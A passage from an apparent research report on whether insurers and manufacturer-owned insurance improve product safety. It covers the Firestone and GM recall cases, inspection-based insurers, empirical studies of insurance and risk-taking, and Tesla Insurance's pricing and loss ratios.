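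NHTSA read the e-mail, but its administrator, Sue Bailey, testified that a member of staff had analysed the report and decided that it did not merit further review, because Firestone had made more than 40 million of the tyres, any tyre can fail, and State Farm's cases were spread over about eight years. This reasoning had some basis. If State Farm's cases were typical of the whole market, there would have been roughly 100 failures nationwide, or about two for every million tyres. The cluster on Explorers was also weaker evidence than it might seem, because the Explorer was the main vehicle that used these tyres. But Bailey conceded that NHTSA could have begun an initial assessment in July 1998.

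An assessment would have allowed NHTSA to request Firestone's claims data. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Office of Defects Investigation* (2002), Firestone had recorded 193 injury claims and 2,288 property damage claims by the time NHTSA opened a case, and was defending 66 lawsuits. Manufacturers had no duty to report these claims or lawsuits before an investigation began. NHTSA therefore knew of too few failures to justify the investigation it needed to learn about the rest.

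Firestone's records were also far more informative than State Farm's. Congressional investigators found that Firestone's factory in Decatur, Illinois, made 17% to 18% of the tyres but accounted for 57% of the tread separations in 1999. A Decatur tyre was therefore about six times as likely to separate as one from another factory, which a motor insurer could not easily have worked out. Firestone also had reason to take such claims seriously, because it had recalled millions of its Firestone 500 tyres in 1978 after an earlier series of failures. Clarence Ditlow, head of the consumer group the Center for Auto Safety, told the committee that in thirty years the group had never found a vehicle defect before the manufacturer did.

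The deadlock ended after a Houston television station broadcast a report on the tyres in February 2000 and complaints to NHTSA increased. In April NHTSA asked Boyden for an update and received information on 70 cases. It opened its investigation on 2 May, more than 21 months after the first e-mail, and Firestone announced a recall of 14.4 million tyres on 9 August. By October 2001 the count had passed 200 deaths and 800 injuries.

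The Firestone episode supports part of the case for outside insurers. State Farm collected the reports mainly to help its staff recover money from manufacturers, and it knew of at least six recoveries from Firestone. An insurer owned by Firestone would have had no such recoveries to pursue. Firestone had admitted no fault in such settlements, but as far as State Farm knew, they were not confidential, so its analysts could search the files for patterns.

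State Farm, the outside insurer, did much less to make Firestone fix the tyres. Six recoveries were trivial to a company of Firestone's size. In August 2000, State Farm told Insurance Journal (2000) that it had only sought reimbursement where the tyres were at fault, and Firestone denied receiving a formal report of a problem from it. State Farm's prepared statement to Congress describes its contacts with NHTSA but mentions no warning to policyholders or change in premiums.

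NHTSA also did not routinely ask insurers for information. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General examined 38 cases in which NHTSA's analysts had recommended an investigation, and found no evidence in any of them that the analysts had sought information from insurers or similar sources. Staff worried that an enquiry might give a manufacturer bad publicity before there was good evidence against it. In October 2000 Congress passed the TREAD Act, which requires manufacturers, but not insurers, to send NHTSA regular reports on claims, deaths and injuries.

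### The General Motors ignition switch

In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars, the ignition key could turn too easily from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the power steering and power brakes stopped working, and the airbags would not deploy in a crash. GM began selling cars with this ignition switch in the 2003 model year and recalled them only in 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall*, the first recall covered 619,122 cars, and GM added 748,024 two weeks later.

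GM's board asked the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why this had taken so long. Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for GM, but his findings were harsh. In *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) describes how the company sent proposed changes to the switch through a series of committees, which were supposed to include engineers who could recognise effects on other parts of the car. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), a summary for a Senate subcommittee, he said that engineers knew about the stalling from the start but did not consider it a safety problem. Those who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags, so they weighed the cost of a better switch only against the annoyance to customers.

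The share of the harm GM would have to pay for hardly mattered here, because its engineers had estimated the expected harm from crashes at close to zero. Claims should have corrected that estimate. From 2006 GM's lawyers began to see claims from crashes in which the airbags had failed. *A Failure to Start*, an article in ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers, reports that GM's safety lawyers and litigation lawyers sat on committees that decided which cases to settle, with support from engineers and claims staff. In principle this was a good feedback loop, because the people who approved the payments could talk directly to people who understood the cars.

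The committees existed mainly to value claims and forecast settlements. Only some of the lawyers believed that they should also look for patterns that pointed to a safety problem. When one junior lawyer raised a possible recall, colleagues replied that the engineers were already working on it. Settling a claim closed the file without establishing why the airbags had failed, and the claimant, who had the most reason to find out, stopped pursuing the case.

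The engineer who had approved the switch, although it fell far short of GM's own specification, authorised a stronger one in 2006 without changing the part number. Because the switch appeared unchanged, crash investigators spent years trying to understand why cars from the 2008 model year onwards had so few of these failures. The engineer later told them, falsely, that the switch had never changed.

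By 2011 GM staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures and knew that the switch might be the cause. GM's outside lawyers warned that it could face punitive damages for leaving the problem alone for so long. GM still showed little urgency. Insurance Journal (2014) highlighted a passage in the report about a product safety team that drove around a company parking lot to try to reproduce drivers' complaints. In 2013 an expert working for the lawyer of an injured person's family took old and new switches apart and showed that they were different. GM then took another ten months to announce a recall.

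The ACC Docket article argues that Valukas was too hard on the lawyers. It notes that he never tested whether the claims formed a trend that anyone could have detected at the time. In its invented example, ignition claims rise over seven years from 3 to 5, 7, 8, 8, 10 and 12, but claims about several other components rise too, and few lawyers would pick out the ignition as the dangerous part. Claims can also increase because one successful lawsuit encourages others. These are fair objections to judging the lawyers by the number of claims, but they apply less to the content of the claims. Even a few cases of airbags failing to deploy in serious frontal crashes call for an explanation. By 2011 the lawyers also had an explicit warning, so they didn't need to detect a trend.

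Other critics thought Valukas was too easy on GM. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) wrote to him that his report had left out evidence that senior managers did regard stalling as a safety defect. The group also pointed to the reports that GM had been sending NHTSA under the rules Congress introduced after Firestone. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* counts 2,004 claims of death or injury in these reports for the recalled models up to 2013. Many of those crashes may have been unrelated to the switch. Still, NHTSA had the kind of claims data it had lacked in the Firestone case, and it did not find the defect from them. In 2007 it had even looked at airbag failures in GM cars, according to Automotive Fleet's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*.

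Outside insurers did no better at finding the defect. Most Cobalt owners had ordinary motor insurance, but it was a Wisconsin state trooper and a team of crash researchers at Indiana University who connected the switch with the airbags in 2007. GM also greatly undercounted the deaths. It knew of about a dozen at the time of the recall, but the compensation fund it set up afterwards, which accepted weaker proof than a court would, eventually paid claims for 124. A manufacturer that judges a defect by the claims it has linked to it may be counting only a small fraction of the harm.

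Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM paid a $35 million penalty for failing to report the defect within the legal deadline of five working days. General Motors' *GM Receives Extremely ‘Thorough,’ ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Valukas Report* (2014) said that fifteen employees had lost their jobs or left and that the investigation had found no conspiracy or cover-up. If that finding is right, the case is stronger evidence that a manufacturer can pay claims without understanding them than that manufacturers hide what they know.

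### How far two cases can be trusted

Firestone and GM both handled claims against themselves, and outside insurers covered most of the cars in both cases, so the presence of an outside insurer does not distinguish the two. State Farm's e-mail shows that an outside insurer could notice a defect, but other insurers missed the Cobalt's for years.

Both cases are also famous because they went badly, so they can show how a feedback loop breaks but not how often it does. Bailey testified that NHTSA opened 80 to 100 defect investigations a year and that more than half led to recalls. Manufacturers carried out about 200 more recalls each year without NHTSA's influence. Some of those presumably began when a manufacturer read its own claims and acted on them, but such recalls don't prompt congressional hearings. There is also no count of defects that an insurer noticed early and a manufacturer quietly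 repaired.

GM also went bankrupt in 2009, during the investigation, and one of its main suppliers had gone bankrupt too. Claims against GM arrived one at a time as paper files and lawsuits. A carmaker that receives driving data from every crash might spot a similar pattern much sooner, though GM already held data that its investigators failed to use.

### Insurers that inspected what they insured

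Some insurers have made it their main business to inspect equipment before it fails, which neither State Farm nor GM's settlement committees did. The practice began with steam boilers. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the following year. It inspected customers' boilers regularly and paid if one exploded. Boiler insurers have traditionally spent an unusually large part of their premiums on inspection.

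Boilers suited this arrangement. Corrosion, scale and jammed safety valves are warning signs of an explosion that a trained inspector can find. The insurer was independent of both the boiler's maker and its owner, and it could refuse to cover an owner who ignored its advice. Many states later accepted insurers' inspections in place of their own, so a boiler that failed one could be shut down. The engineers who wrote a national boiler code in 1915 also drew on what insurers had learned.

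Similarly, fire insurers backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which opened in 1894 and became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), because they needed to know which new electrical devices would cause fires in the buildings they covered. The insurers, not UL, paid for the fire damage. Over time, manufacturers replaced insurers as UL's source of funding, and they now pay to have their own products tested.

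In theory this should have made UL lenient. An AI Frontiers article, whose author favours compulsory insurance for AI developers, attributes UL's continued success to buyers, who want an honest test of products that might hurt them. Buyer demand can't be the whole explanation, since a fire in one flat may spread to the neighbours, and few people choosing a kettle know much about how laboratories test them. Building codes, local electrical inspectors and large retailers also require a mark from a recognised laboratory, and UL would lose its main asset if these outsiders stopped trusting it.

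Nuclear power has both kinds of insurer, one independent and one owned by the companies it insures. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover per reactor, so the government promised another $500 million. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, now provides the first layer of liability cover, which has been $500 million per site since 2024. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that the pool sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares its recommendations with the operators. It has no competitor for this cover, so no rival can copy its advice or take customers who dislike that advice.

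The operators fund the second layer. If an accident does more harm than the first layer covers, they owe up to about $166 million for every large commercial reactor in the country, payable at no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. With some 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers total roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further harm.

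If an accident did $10 billion of harm to the public, the pool would pay the first $500 million and the operators of the 95 reactors would pay the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. An operator that caused the accident and owned one reactor would pay 1% of the harm through this second layer, the same as any other operator with one reactor. The scheme therefore adds little to an operator's reason to prevent its own accidents, but it gives operators a reason to care about accidents at each other's plants. Operators have a stronger reason to be careful, because an accident can destroy the plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million for the public's claims and legal costs, while the clean-up cost around $1 billion.

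The Three Mile Island accident also led nuclear plant operators to start inspecting each other. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 and, a year later, a mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacing lost power. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout reports that commentators have found INPO very effective. In the best-known example, after a utility's managers ignored warnings, INPO sent those warnings to the company's board and the federal nuclear regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

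| Body | What it inspects | Who owns or funds it | Who pays if it misses a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford Steam Boiler | Customers' boilers | Outside shareholders | The company itself |
| UL in its early years | Electrical goods | Fire insurers | The fire insurers |
| UL today | Electrical and other goods | Manufacturers, through fees | Victims, their insurers and the manufacturer |
| American Nuclear Insurers | Nuclear plants | Outside insurers | The pool, up to its limit |
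| NEIL and INPO | Nuclear plants | The plants' operators | All the operators, through NEIL |

INPO and NEIL are the best evidence that an insurer can be strict with its owners. They seem to have been strict because each nuclear operator would suffer from the others' mistakes, a condition that a single company's captive insurer lacks. An accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor, and the operators knew that the government would regulate them more heavily if they failed to police themselves. Trout lists peer pressure, this shared reputation and the threat of regulation as the conditions that made the system work. GM's settlement committees faced no comparable pressure from other carmakers, which would have gained customers from the Cobalt's failure.

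It is hard to say how much of the nuclear industry's safety record is due to insurance, because the federal regulator also licenses every reactor and keeps its own inspectors at the plants. The nuclear precedent is also weak evidence about manufacturers, because Price-Anderson insurance covers whoever is legally liable, including the company that designed the reactor, so the operators pay for the designer's mistakes.

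## Statistical studies of whether insurance makes products and drivers safer

As with nuclear power, regulation and technology usually change at the same time as insurance, which makes the effect of insurance on safety hard to measure. Economists can sometimes isolate that effect when a law changes who pays for accidents in one place but not in a similar place nearby. The best studies of this kind concern petrol stations, factories, drivers and private pilots. Nearly all of them measure the behaviour of people or firms that use something dangerous rather than the behaviour of its maker.

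### Leaking fuel tanks

In the late 1980s, new US federal rules required the owners of underground fuel tanks, most of them petrol stations, to show they could pay for a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund to insure them. Owners typically paid $100 per tank a year, whether the tank was new fibreglass or rusting steel, and a tax on petrol covered the rest. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its station owners had to buy private insurance.

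Private insurers based their premiums on risk. One charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner replacing a tank could pay about $3,000 extra for a double-walled one and save premiums worth more than $5,300 over thirty years. Under a flat fee, the owner could not have recovered the extra cost through lower premiums.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Michigan's annual rate fell from 6.5 leaks per 100 facilities before the change to 2.6 after it, while Illinois's fell from 5.2 to 2.8. Leaks were falling everywhere because federal standards were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks, so the effect of the change is measured by the additional fall in Michigan's rate, which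 was 1.5 leaks per 100 facilities, or 23% of its original rate. Over eight years that comes to about 3,200 avoided leaks, which would have cost some $400 million to clean up.

The change in behaviour came from the station owners. Stations closed at almost the same rate in Michigan and Illinois, so Michigan did not simply lose more of them. Either the leakiest stations closed first or the owners of the remaining stations looked after their tanks better, and a risk-based premium would encourage both.

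The main weakness is the quality of the records. Installation dates were missing for 14% of the tanks in Michigan, 53% in Illinois and 64% in Indiana, so Yin and colleagues had to estimate how many stations were open each year. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, which may have given it more room to improve. Owners with private insurance had an extra reason to hide a leak, since one insurer added 10% to 20% to the premium after a claim. Yin and colleagues doubt that many owners hid leaks, because the fine for failing to report one was $11,000 a day and inspectors checked the site whenever an owner removed a tank.

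The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it can't show whether either is safer than no insurance, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. It is strong evidence that how an insurer sets prices matters. But it concerns small businesses that might not survive a large clean-up bill. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that fines don't work well on such judgment-proof firms. A large carmaker is rarely in that position, so insurance may do less to improve its safety.

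### Polluting factories in China

A factory resembles a carmaker more than a petrol station does, because it creates the danger itself. Chinese authorities introduced environmental liability insurance in different places at different times, and studies of it disagree. In *New evidence of moral hazard*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) used the staggered dates to compare firms that the policies had reached with firms that they had not. They found that firms made less effort to treat their water pollution once the insurance arrived, though the effect was smaller where regulators supervised firms strictly.

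Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Pollution Liability Insurance of Health Risk and Corporate Environmental Performance*, reached the opposite conclusion about listed companies in heavily polluting industries. Companies named on a published list of the insured had better environmental performance, apparently because insurance helped them raise money. *Environmental pollution liability insurance pilot policy and enterprise green transformation* also reports benefits for listed companies from a pilot that began in 2008. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that insurers are effective safety inspectors, because a company with easier access to credit can buy cleaner equipment without an inspection by its insurer, and the companies that bought insurance may already have been more careful.

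The newest study, *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China* (2026), may help to explain the disagreement. It examines a rule in Shenzhen that required electroplating and circuit-board manufacturers to buy this insurance, and compares these firms with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no such rule. Annual environmental violations fell by 0.48 per firm, or 72%, even though only about half of the firms bought a policy.

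The uninsured firms also reduced their violations, and may have done so because they expected to buy insurance eventually at a price that depended on their record. The working paper, Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2024), reported that insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured firms in the same industry, and found suggestive evidence that moral hazard was the reason. If so, firms became more careful when they expected a risk-based premium, then slightly less careful once they were insured. This fits the results from Michigan, though the evidence comes from one small industry in Shenzhen. Recorded violations also depend on how often inspectors visit, and a new insurance rule might have persuaded firms that officials were watching them.

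The factories in Shenzhen faced a premium that an outside insurer would set and keep. Only losses can deter a manufacturer that has its own captive insurer, and this study didn't test how well they do so.

### Drivers who had to buy insurance

Most US states began to require car insurance after 1970. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied road deaths in all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. They used the new laws to estimate what happened when drivers who would otherwise have been uninsured had to buy a policy. Comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would not have isolated this effect, because people might be more likely to buy insurance where the roads are dangerous.

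The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of about 13%. Each one-point drop in that share was associated with about 2% more deaths. Cohen and Dehejia conclude that the newly insured drivers took less care once an insurer would pay for their mistakes.

This estimate is less reliable than it looks. The two figures together imply that a compulsory insurance law raises road deaths by nearly 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found a fall over the whole period and a rise within a four-year window around each law, and neither change was statistically significant. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law, which would have hidden some of the harm. This explanation is plausible but hard to verify.

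Other studies of drivers also have mixed results. *On the Road Again* finds that US states that raised their minimum compulsory cover between 1982 and 2006 tended to have higher death rates. *Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) looks at fourteen states and the District of Columbia, which let unauthorised immigrants obtain driving licences. Liability cover rose by about 1% and claims increased, as did collisions in California, but the study finds no link between the reform and road deaths. The reform changed who could drive legally as well as who had insurance, so it is a less direct test of how insurance affects safety.

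Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that some states' no-fault laws, which limit an injured person's right to sue the driver who caused a crash, raised traffic deaths by about 6%. This may be the more relevant result for automated cars, because drivers might become similarly less careful if a carmaker takes over their liability but still relies on them to watch the road. The carmaker's own incentive to prevent crashes would grow at the same time, but none of these studies measured what carmakers did.

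### Monitored drivers

Insurers can counter this carelessness by monitoring how their customers drive. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large US insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, speed, harsh braking and night driving, and good results earned a discount at renewal. Drivers could see their results online, and the device might beep when they did something that counted against them. The data covered more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

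Jin and Vasserman compared each volunteer's claims during and after monitoring, using unmonitored customers to account for general trends. Volunteers made about nine fewer claims per 1,000 drivers in the monitored six months, a reduction of 23%. Most had the device for only part of that time, and adjusting for this raises the reduction to about 30%. The change in behaviour explains 64% of the difference in claims between the monitored and unmonitored groups, and the rest existed before monitoring because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer.

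The 30% figure applies only to volunteers. Only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the programme, and Jin and Vasserman think that those who refused may have been less able to change how they drove. The insurer also had no record of the volunteers' claims before they joined, so the improvement is inferred from how much their claims rose after the device was removed.

The driver changed while the car stayed the same. Tesla's Safety Score works on a similar principle, but this evidence is of little use once software does the driving. An owner can't make the software brake earlier, so a discount for gentle braking would reward or punish the owner for the maker's engineering. The owner would still decide how far to travel and whether to go out at night. With a supervised system, the owner also decides whether to watch the road, but the device in this study did not record that.

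The insurer kept its monitoring data from competitors. Jin and Vasserman modeled the market to estimate what would happen if the insurer had to make the data public. They found that it would offer smaller rewards for monitoring and collect less data, leaving customers worse off. This is a serious argument for letting insurers keep such data private, although it rests on a simulation. It applies less well to a carmaker whose cars already transmit driving data, because the carmaker doesn't need to pay customers to plug in a device.

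### Pilots who could no longer sue

Small aircraft provide a test of how users behave when the manufacturer is no longer liable. Before 1994, companies such as Cessna and Piper could be sued over any aircraft they had ever built, and thousands of aircraft from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. It applied immediately to about 65% of the fleet, and to other aircraft as they turned 18.

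In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They found that an aircraft's yearly chance of an accident, normally about 0.74%, fell by 11% when its maker stopped being liable. Tabarrok later gave a figure of 13.6% for the published version, in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Because the makers had designed and built the aircraft long before their liability ended, any sudden change in safety had to come from pilots and owners.

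To check the result, Helland and Tabarrok looked at aircraft that turned 18 after the law had passed and found a fall of almost the same size. The effect disappeared when they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987. They also found that owners retired old aircraft sooner and flew much less at night, and that pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

Some of the fall in accidents came from less flying rather than more careful flying. The estimated effect is 19% if accident risk is assumed to change linearly with an aircraft's age, and 11% if the relationship can curve. Comparing only aircraft aged 17 and 19 gave a fall of about 15%, but this was not statistically significant.

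This is the best evidence that a maker's promise to pay can make users less careful. It doesn't show that makers' liability is useless, because Helland and Tabarrok deliberately chose a case in which the makers could no longer do much about safety. The makers also remained liable for the first 18 years of every new aircraft, so they still had reason to design it well. The pilots' response is probably more relevant to supervised cars than to driverless ones, whose passengers have few precautions to take.

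### Makers that pay for repairs

A warranty is closer to manufacturer-provided insurance, although it normally covers repairs and not injuries. The double-walled fuel tanks that insurers favoured came with a 30-year warranty against corrosion, and they were much less likely to corrode. Studies of consumer goods have had mixed results. In 1981 Jennifer Gerner and Keith Bryant found little evidence that warranties on household appliances were a reliable guide to quality. In 1985 Joshua Wiener compared warranties with reliability ratings for appliances and motor vehicles, and found that products with better warranties were generally more reliable.

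Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that warranties make products more reliable. A company that already makes reliable cars can offer a long warranty cheaply, as Grossman's theory predicts. To find out whether paying for failures changes what a maker does, a study would have to follow similar products whose maker pays in some cases but not in others.

Jose Guajardo and colleagues came close to this in a 2012 study of aircraft engines. Some customers paid the engine maker for the labour and parts in each repair, so the maker earned more when engines needed more work. Others paid according to how much the engine flew, so the maker bore the cost of repairs. After adjusting for customers choosing their own contracts, the researchers found that engines were 25% to 40% more reliable under the second arrangement. The maker seems to have serviced those engines more often and more thoroughly.

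The maker's behaviour did change in this case, as supporters of manufacturer-provided insurance would expect. But the study covers only one manufacturer, and the improvement came from maintenance rather than a better design. A rare software fault that injures a stranger is also much easier to miss than an engine that is out of service, which airlines notice immediately.

### What a direct test would need

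None of these studies compares makers that insure their products with makers that don't. A direct test would follow several carmakers for several years before and after they began to pay for their customers' crashes, and compare them with similar carmakers that left this to outside insurers. It would need crash figures from police, hospitals or outside insurers, because a maker's own claims records depend partly on which claims it accepts. It would also need data on how many of its own cars each maker insured and how much of the risk it passed to reinsurers, since both affect its incentive to prevent crashes.

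When an affiliated insurer opens in one state at a time, comparing the maker's cars in states where it sells insurance with the same cars elsewhere may not reveal its effect on safety, because carmakers usually send the same software to every state. If paying claims in Arizona led the maker to fix a fault, cars in Ohio would receive the fix too, and the comparison would show no difference even though the incentive had worked.

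A study could fairly easily find enough minor crashes to compare two fleets. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in crash rates between fleets of equal size, it would need about 1,500 crashes in each. If 2% of cars crash each year, 75,000 cars per fleet would provide that many in a year. Deaths are far rarer, at roughly one per 100 million miles, so the same test for deaths would need around 150 billion miles of driving in each fleet.

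The small number of makers is a harder problem. Data from a million cars could show that one maker's cars became safer after it began insuring them, but not that insurance was the reason. The maker might have installed better sensors that same year, or started insuring its cars because it already knew they were improving.

Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing different faults within the same company. When a carmaker starts paying for crashes, it gains a new reason to fix faults that cause them, but not faults that only annoy customers, such as a frozen entertainment screen. If insurance works as its supporters hope, the carmaker should begin to fix crash-causing faults faster relative to the others, and carmakers without an insurer should show no such change. Researchers would need to know when each fault was first reported and when it was repaired, and few outsiders have those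 dates.

The study would also have to separate the maker's response from the driver's. Helland and Tabarrok's ideal experiment would randomly assign liability rules to makers and customers separately, so that some makers would be liable even though their customers received no compensation. A regulator could approximate this by charging some makers for their crashes and paying the money into a public fund. Drivers would keep their ordinary insurance, so any change in the cars' software would come from the maker.

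Data on fuel tank leaks might also help show whether an outside insurer improves safety when a company already bears its own losses. Federal rules allowed large fuel companies to insure themselves if they passed strict financial tests. After Michigan closed its public fund, a researcher could have compared leaks at self-insured stations with leaks at privately insured stations that had tanks of the same age and type. The station owners did not make the tanks, but the comparison would show whether a company that pays for its own accidents is as careful as one that must also satisfy an insurer.

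## Tesla Insurance: prices, losses and what they reveal

Few outsiders know when a carmaker found and fixed each fault in its cars. But Tesla's insurance companies must file their accounts and proposed prices with state regulators, so outsiders can see how much they charged, how much they owed in claims, and how both changed as Tesla took on more of the risk.

### From partner policies to its own insurers

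Tesla began by putting its name on another company's policy, launching InsureMyTesla in the United States with the insurer Liberty Mutual in 2017. *Tesla Enters American Insurance Market* (D'Allegro, 2017) reported that the policy covered only Teslas and replaced a car destroyed in its first year with a new one.

In August 2019 Tesla started selling own-brand insurance policies in California, promising rates up to 20% lower, and in some cases 30%, according to Coverager's *Introducing Tesla Insurance*. State National issued the policies as a fronting insurer. In *Tesla insurance product to be fronted by Markel's State National*, Evans (2019) could not tell from the 4,000-page filing which company would carry most of the risk. The filing also offered credits for cars that could do more of the driving themselves. These credits could not have been based on the programme's own claims, because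 it had not yet sold a policy.

In January 2022, Tesla bought Balboa, a dormant insurance company owned by Bank of America, along with its two subsidiaries. Balboa had passed its old liabilities to another insurer but kept its licences. Zawacki (2022), an analyst at the data company S&P Global, explains that buying such a shell lets a company start selling policies sooner than founding an insurer would. Tesla renamed the three companies Tesla Insurance Company, Tesla Property & Casualty and Tesla General Insurance. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Report of Examination of the Tesla Insurance Company* (2024), Tesla's finance chief, Zach Kirkhorn, chaired the insurer's three-member board until August 2023. As chair, the executive in charge of Tesla's budget could see what its customers' crashes cost.

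In April 2022 Kirkhorn told investors that Tesla was now the underwriter in three new states, Virginia, Colorado and Oregon, and was "holding the risk" (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Insurance Turning ‘Nightmare’ Claims Experience Into ‘Dream’*, 2022). Tesla proposed to start underwriting in California in April 2023 (Coverager, *Tesla files new insurance program in California*), but its own company did not begin doing so until the third quarter of 2024. Tesla offered State National's customers a one-time 5% discount to switch.

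According to S&P Global (2026), Tesla's own insurers wrote 21.2% of Tesla Insurance's premiums in 2022, 32.6% in 2024 and 75.9% in 2025. 2025 was therefore the first year in which they carried most of the business. They still don't sell everywhere. *Tesla Insurance blocked in New York over Tesla-only auto coverage* (Beinsure, 2026) reports that New York rejected a filing in 2026 because it would have covered only Teslas.

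### How Tesla sets the price

Outside California, a customer's premium depends on the car, the address, the mileage, the chosen cover and a Safety Score out of 100. The car records behaviour such as hard braking, following too closely and driving late at night. Tesla uses these records to predict how many collisions the owner would have per million miles driven without FSD, according to its *Safety Score* page. New customers start with an assumed score of 90, and the premium can change every month. In a Florida filing described in Coverager's *Tesla Insurance is heading to Florida*, the score could raise or lower the premium by as much as 50%.

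Kirkhorn said in 2021 that customers who used the score were 30% less likely to have a collision than those who didn't. Divine's *Driving Disruption* quotes him as saying this meant the product was working. The difference may be partly because careful drivers were more willing to use the score, as Jin and Vasserman found with another insurer's monitoring programme.

Tesla shows customers in California a Safety Score but does not use it to set their premiums. California accounted for 70% of the premiums that Tesla's own companies wrote in 2025, so Tesla priced most of that business without the driving data that was supposed to give it an advantage over other insurers.

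Customers in some states can also pay less by letting the software drive. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* gives this formula:

Score with FSD = (share of miles driven with FSD × 100) + (remaining share × ordinary score)

A driver with an ordinary score of 80 who uses FSD for 60% of miles gets 92 (60 + 32). A worse driver, with an ordinary score of 60, also gets 92 by using FSD for 80% of miles. A driver who already scores 100 gains nothing from using FSD.

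Tesla's Safety Score automatically gives every mile driven with FSD (Supervised) a perfect 100. The formula would give the same result whether FSD never crashed or crashed more often than the owner. Tesla's actuaries may have evidence that justifies the 100, but customers can't find it in the score.

The formula also weakens the penalty for drivers who don't supervise. In the original Safety Score, drivers lost points if they ignored three warnings in one trip and the car switched Autopilot off. The current version still penalizes disengagement, according to *Tesla Launches Safety Score 3.0*, a post by the car accessory seller TParts. But the penalty affects only the ordinary score, which matters less the more someone uses FSD. For a driver who uses FSD for 90% of miles, losing 20 points from the ordinary score lowers the final score by only 2. The drivers who most need to supervise the software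 therefore face the smallest increase in premiums for failing to do so.

This version of the score arrived in April 2026, so it can't have caused the 2025 losses. Tesla had introduced a simpler discount in Texas and Arizona in February 2025, of up to 10% for customers who used FSD for at least half their miles.

A discount like this from an outside insurer would be some evidence that the insurer expected fewer claims. Tesla has another reason to offer it, as InsideEVs' *Tesla Needs You To Use Full Self-Driving So Badly It's Offering Insurance* pointed out, because it also sells the software, then for $99 a month. If a customer pays $200 a month for insurance, the full discount costs Tesla at most $20. If the discount persuades that customer to subscribe to FSD, Tesla takes in at least $79 a month more, even if the software prevents no crashes. An outside insurer would lose the $20 unless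 claims fell. Lemonade, which sells no driving software, charges half price for each mile driven with FSD, according to Phillips (2026), in *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile a Tesla*.

### The accounts

Tesla's insurance business took in $1.37 billion in premiums in 2025, 40.7% more than in 2024. State National still issued $329 million of that, and Tesla's own three companies wrote the remaining $1.04 billion. Their direct loss ratio, before reinsurance, was 100.4%, against 61.5% for US private car insurance as a whole. To match the industry's ratio on the same claims, Tesla's companies would have had to charge about 63% more. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Premiums Soared in 2025 With Loss Ratios Worse Than Industry* (2026) noted that the gap had stayed near 40 percentage points for three years.

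The three companies had very different years. The table combines S&P Global's loss ratios with underwriting results (premiums minus claims and expenses) from Coverager's *Tesla’s licensed carriers report 2025 results* and *Tesla’s licensed carriers report Q2 2026 results*.

| Company | Main states | Loss ratio, 2024 | Loss ratio, 2025 | Underwriting result, 2025 | Underwriting result, first half of 2026 |
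|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Insurance Company | California, Illinois | 116.8% | 115.6% | −$188.6 million | −$32.5 million |
| Tesla Property & Casualty | Texas, Colorado, Utah and others | 98.6% | 66.7% | +$33.8 million | +$59.8 million |
| Tesla General Insurance | Arizona, Nevada, Oregon, Virginia | 105.1% | 76.4% | +$7.7 million | +$25.3 million |

S&P Global also reports a net loss of $182.7 million for 2025. The three underwriting results add up to a loss of only $147.1 million, so the larger figure is probably for Tesla Insurance Company alone. The loss is after reinsurance, so Tesla covered it with its own money. The insurer had $31 million of capital at the end of 2022, so Tesla must have put in much more since then.

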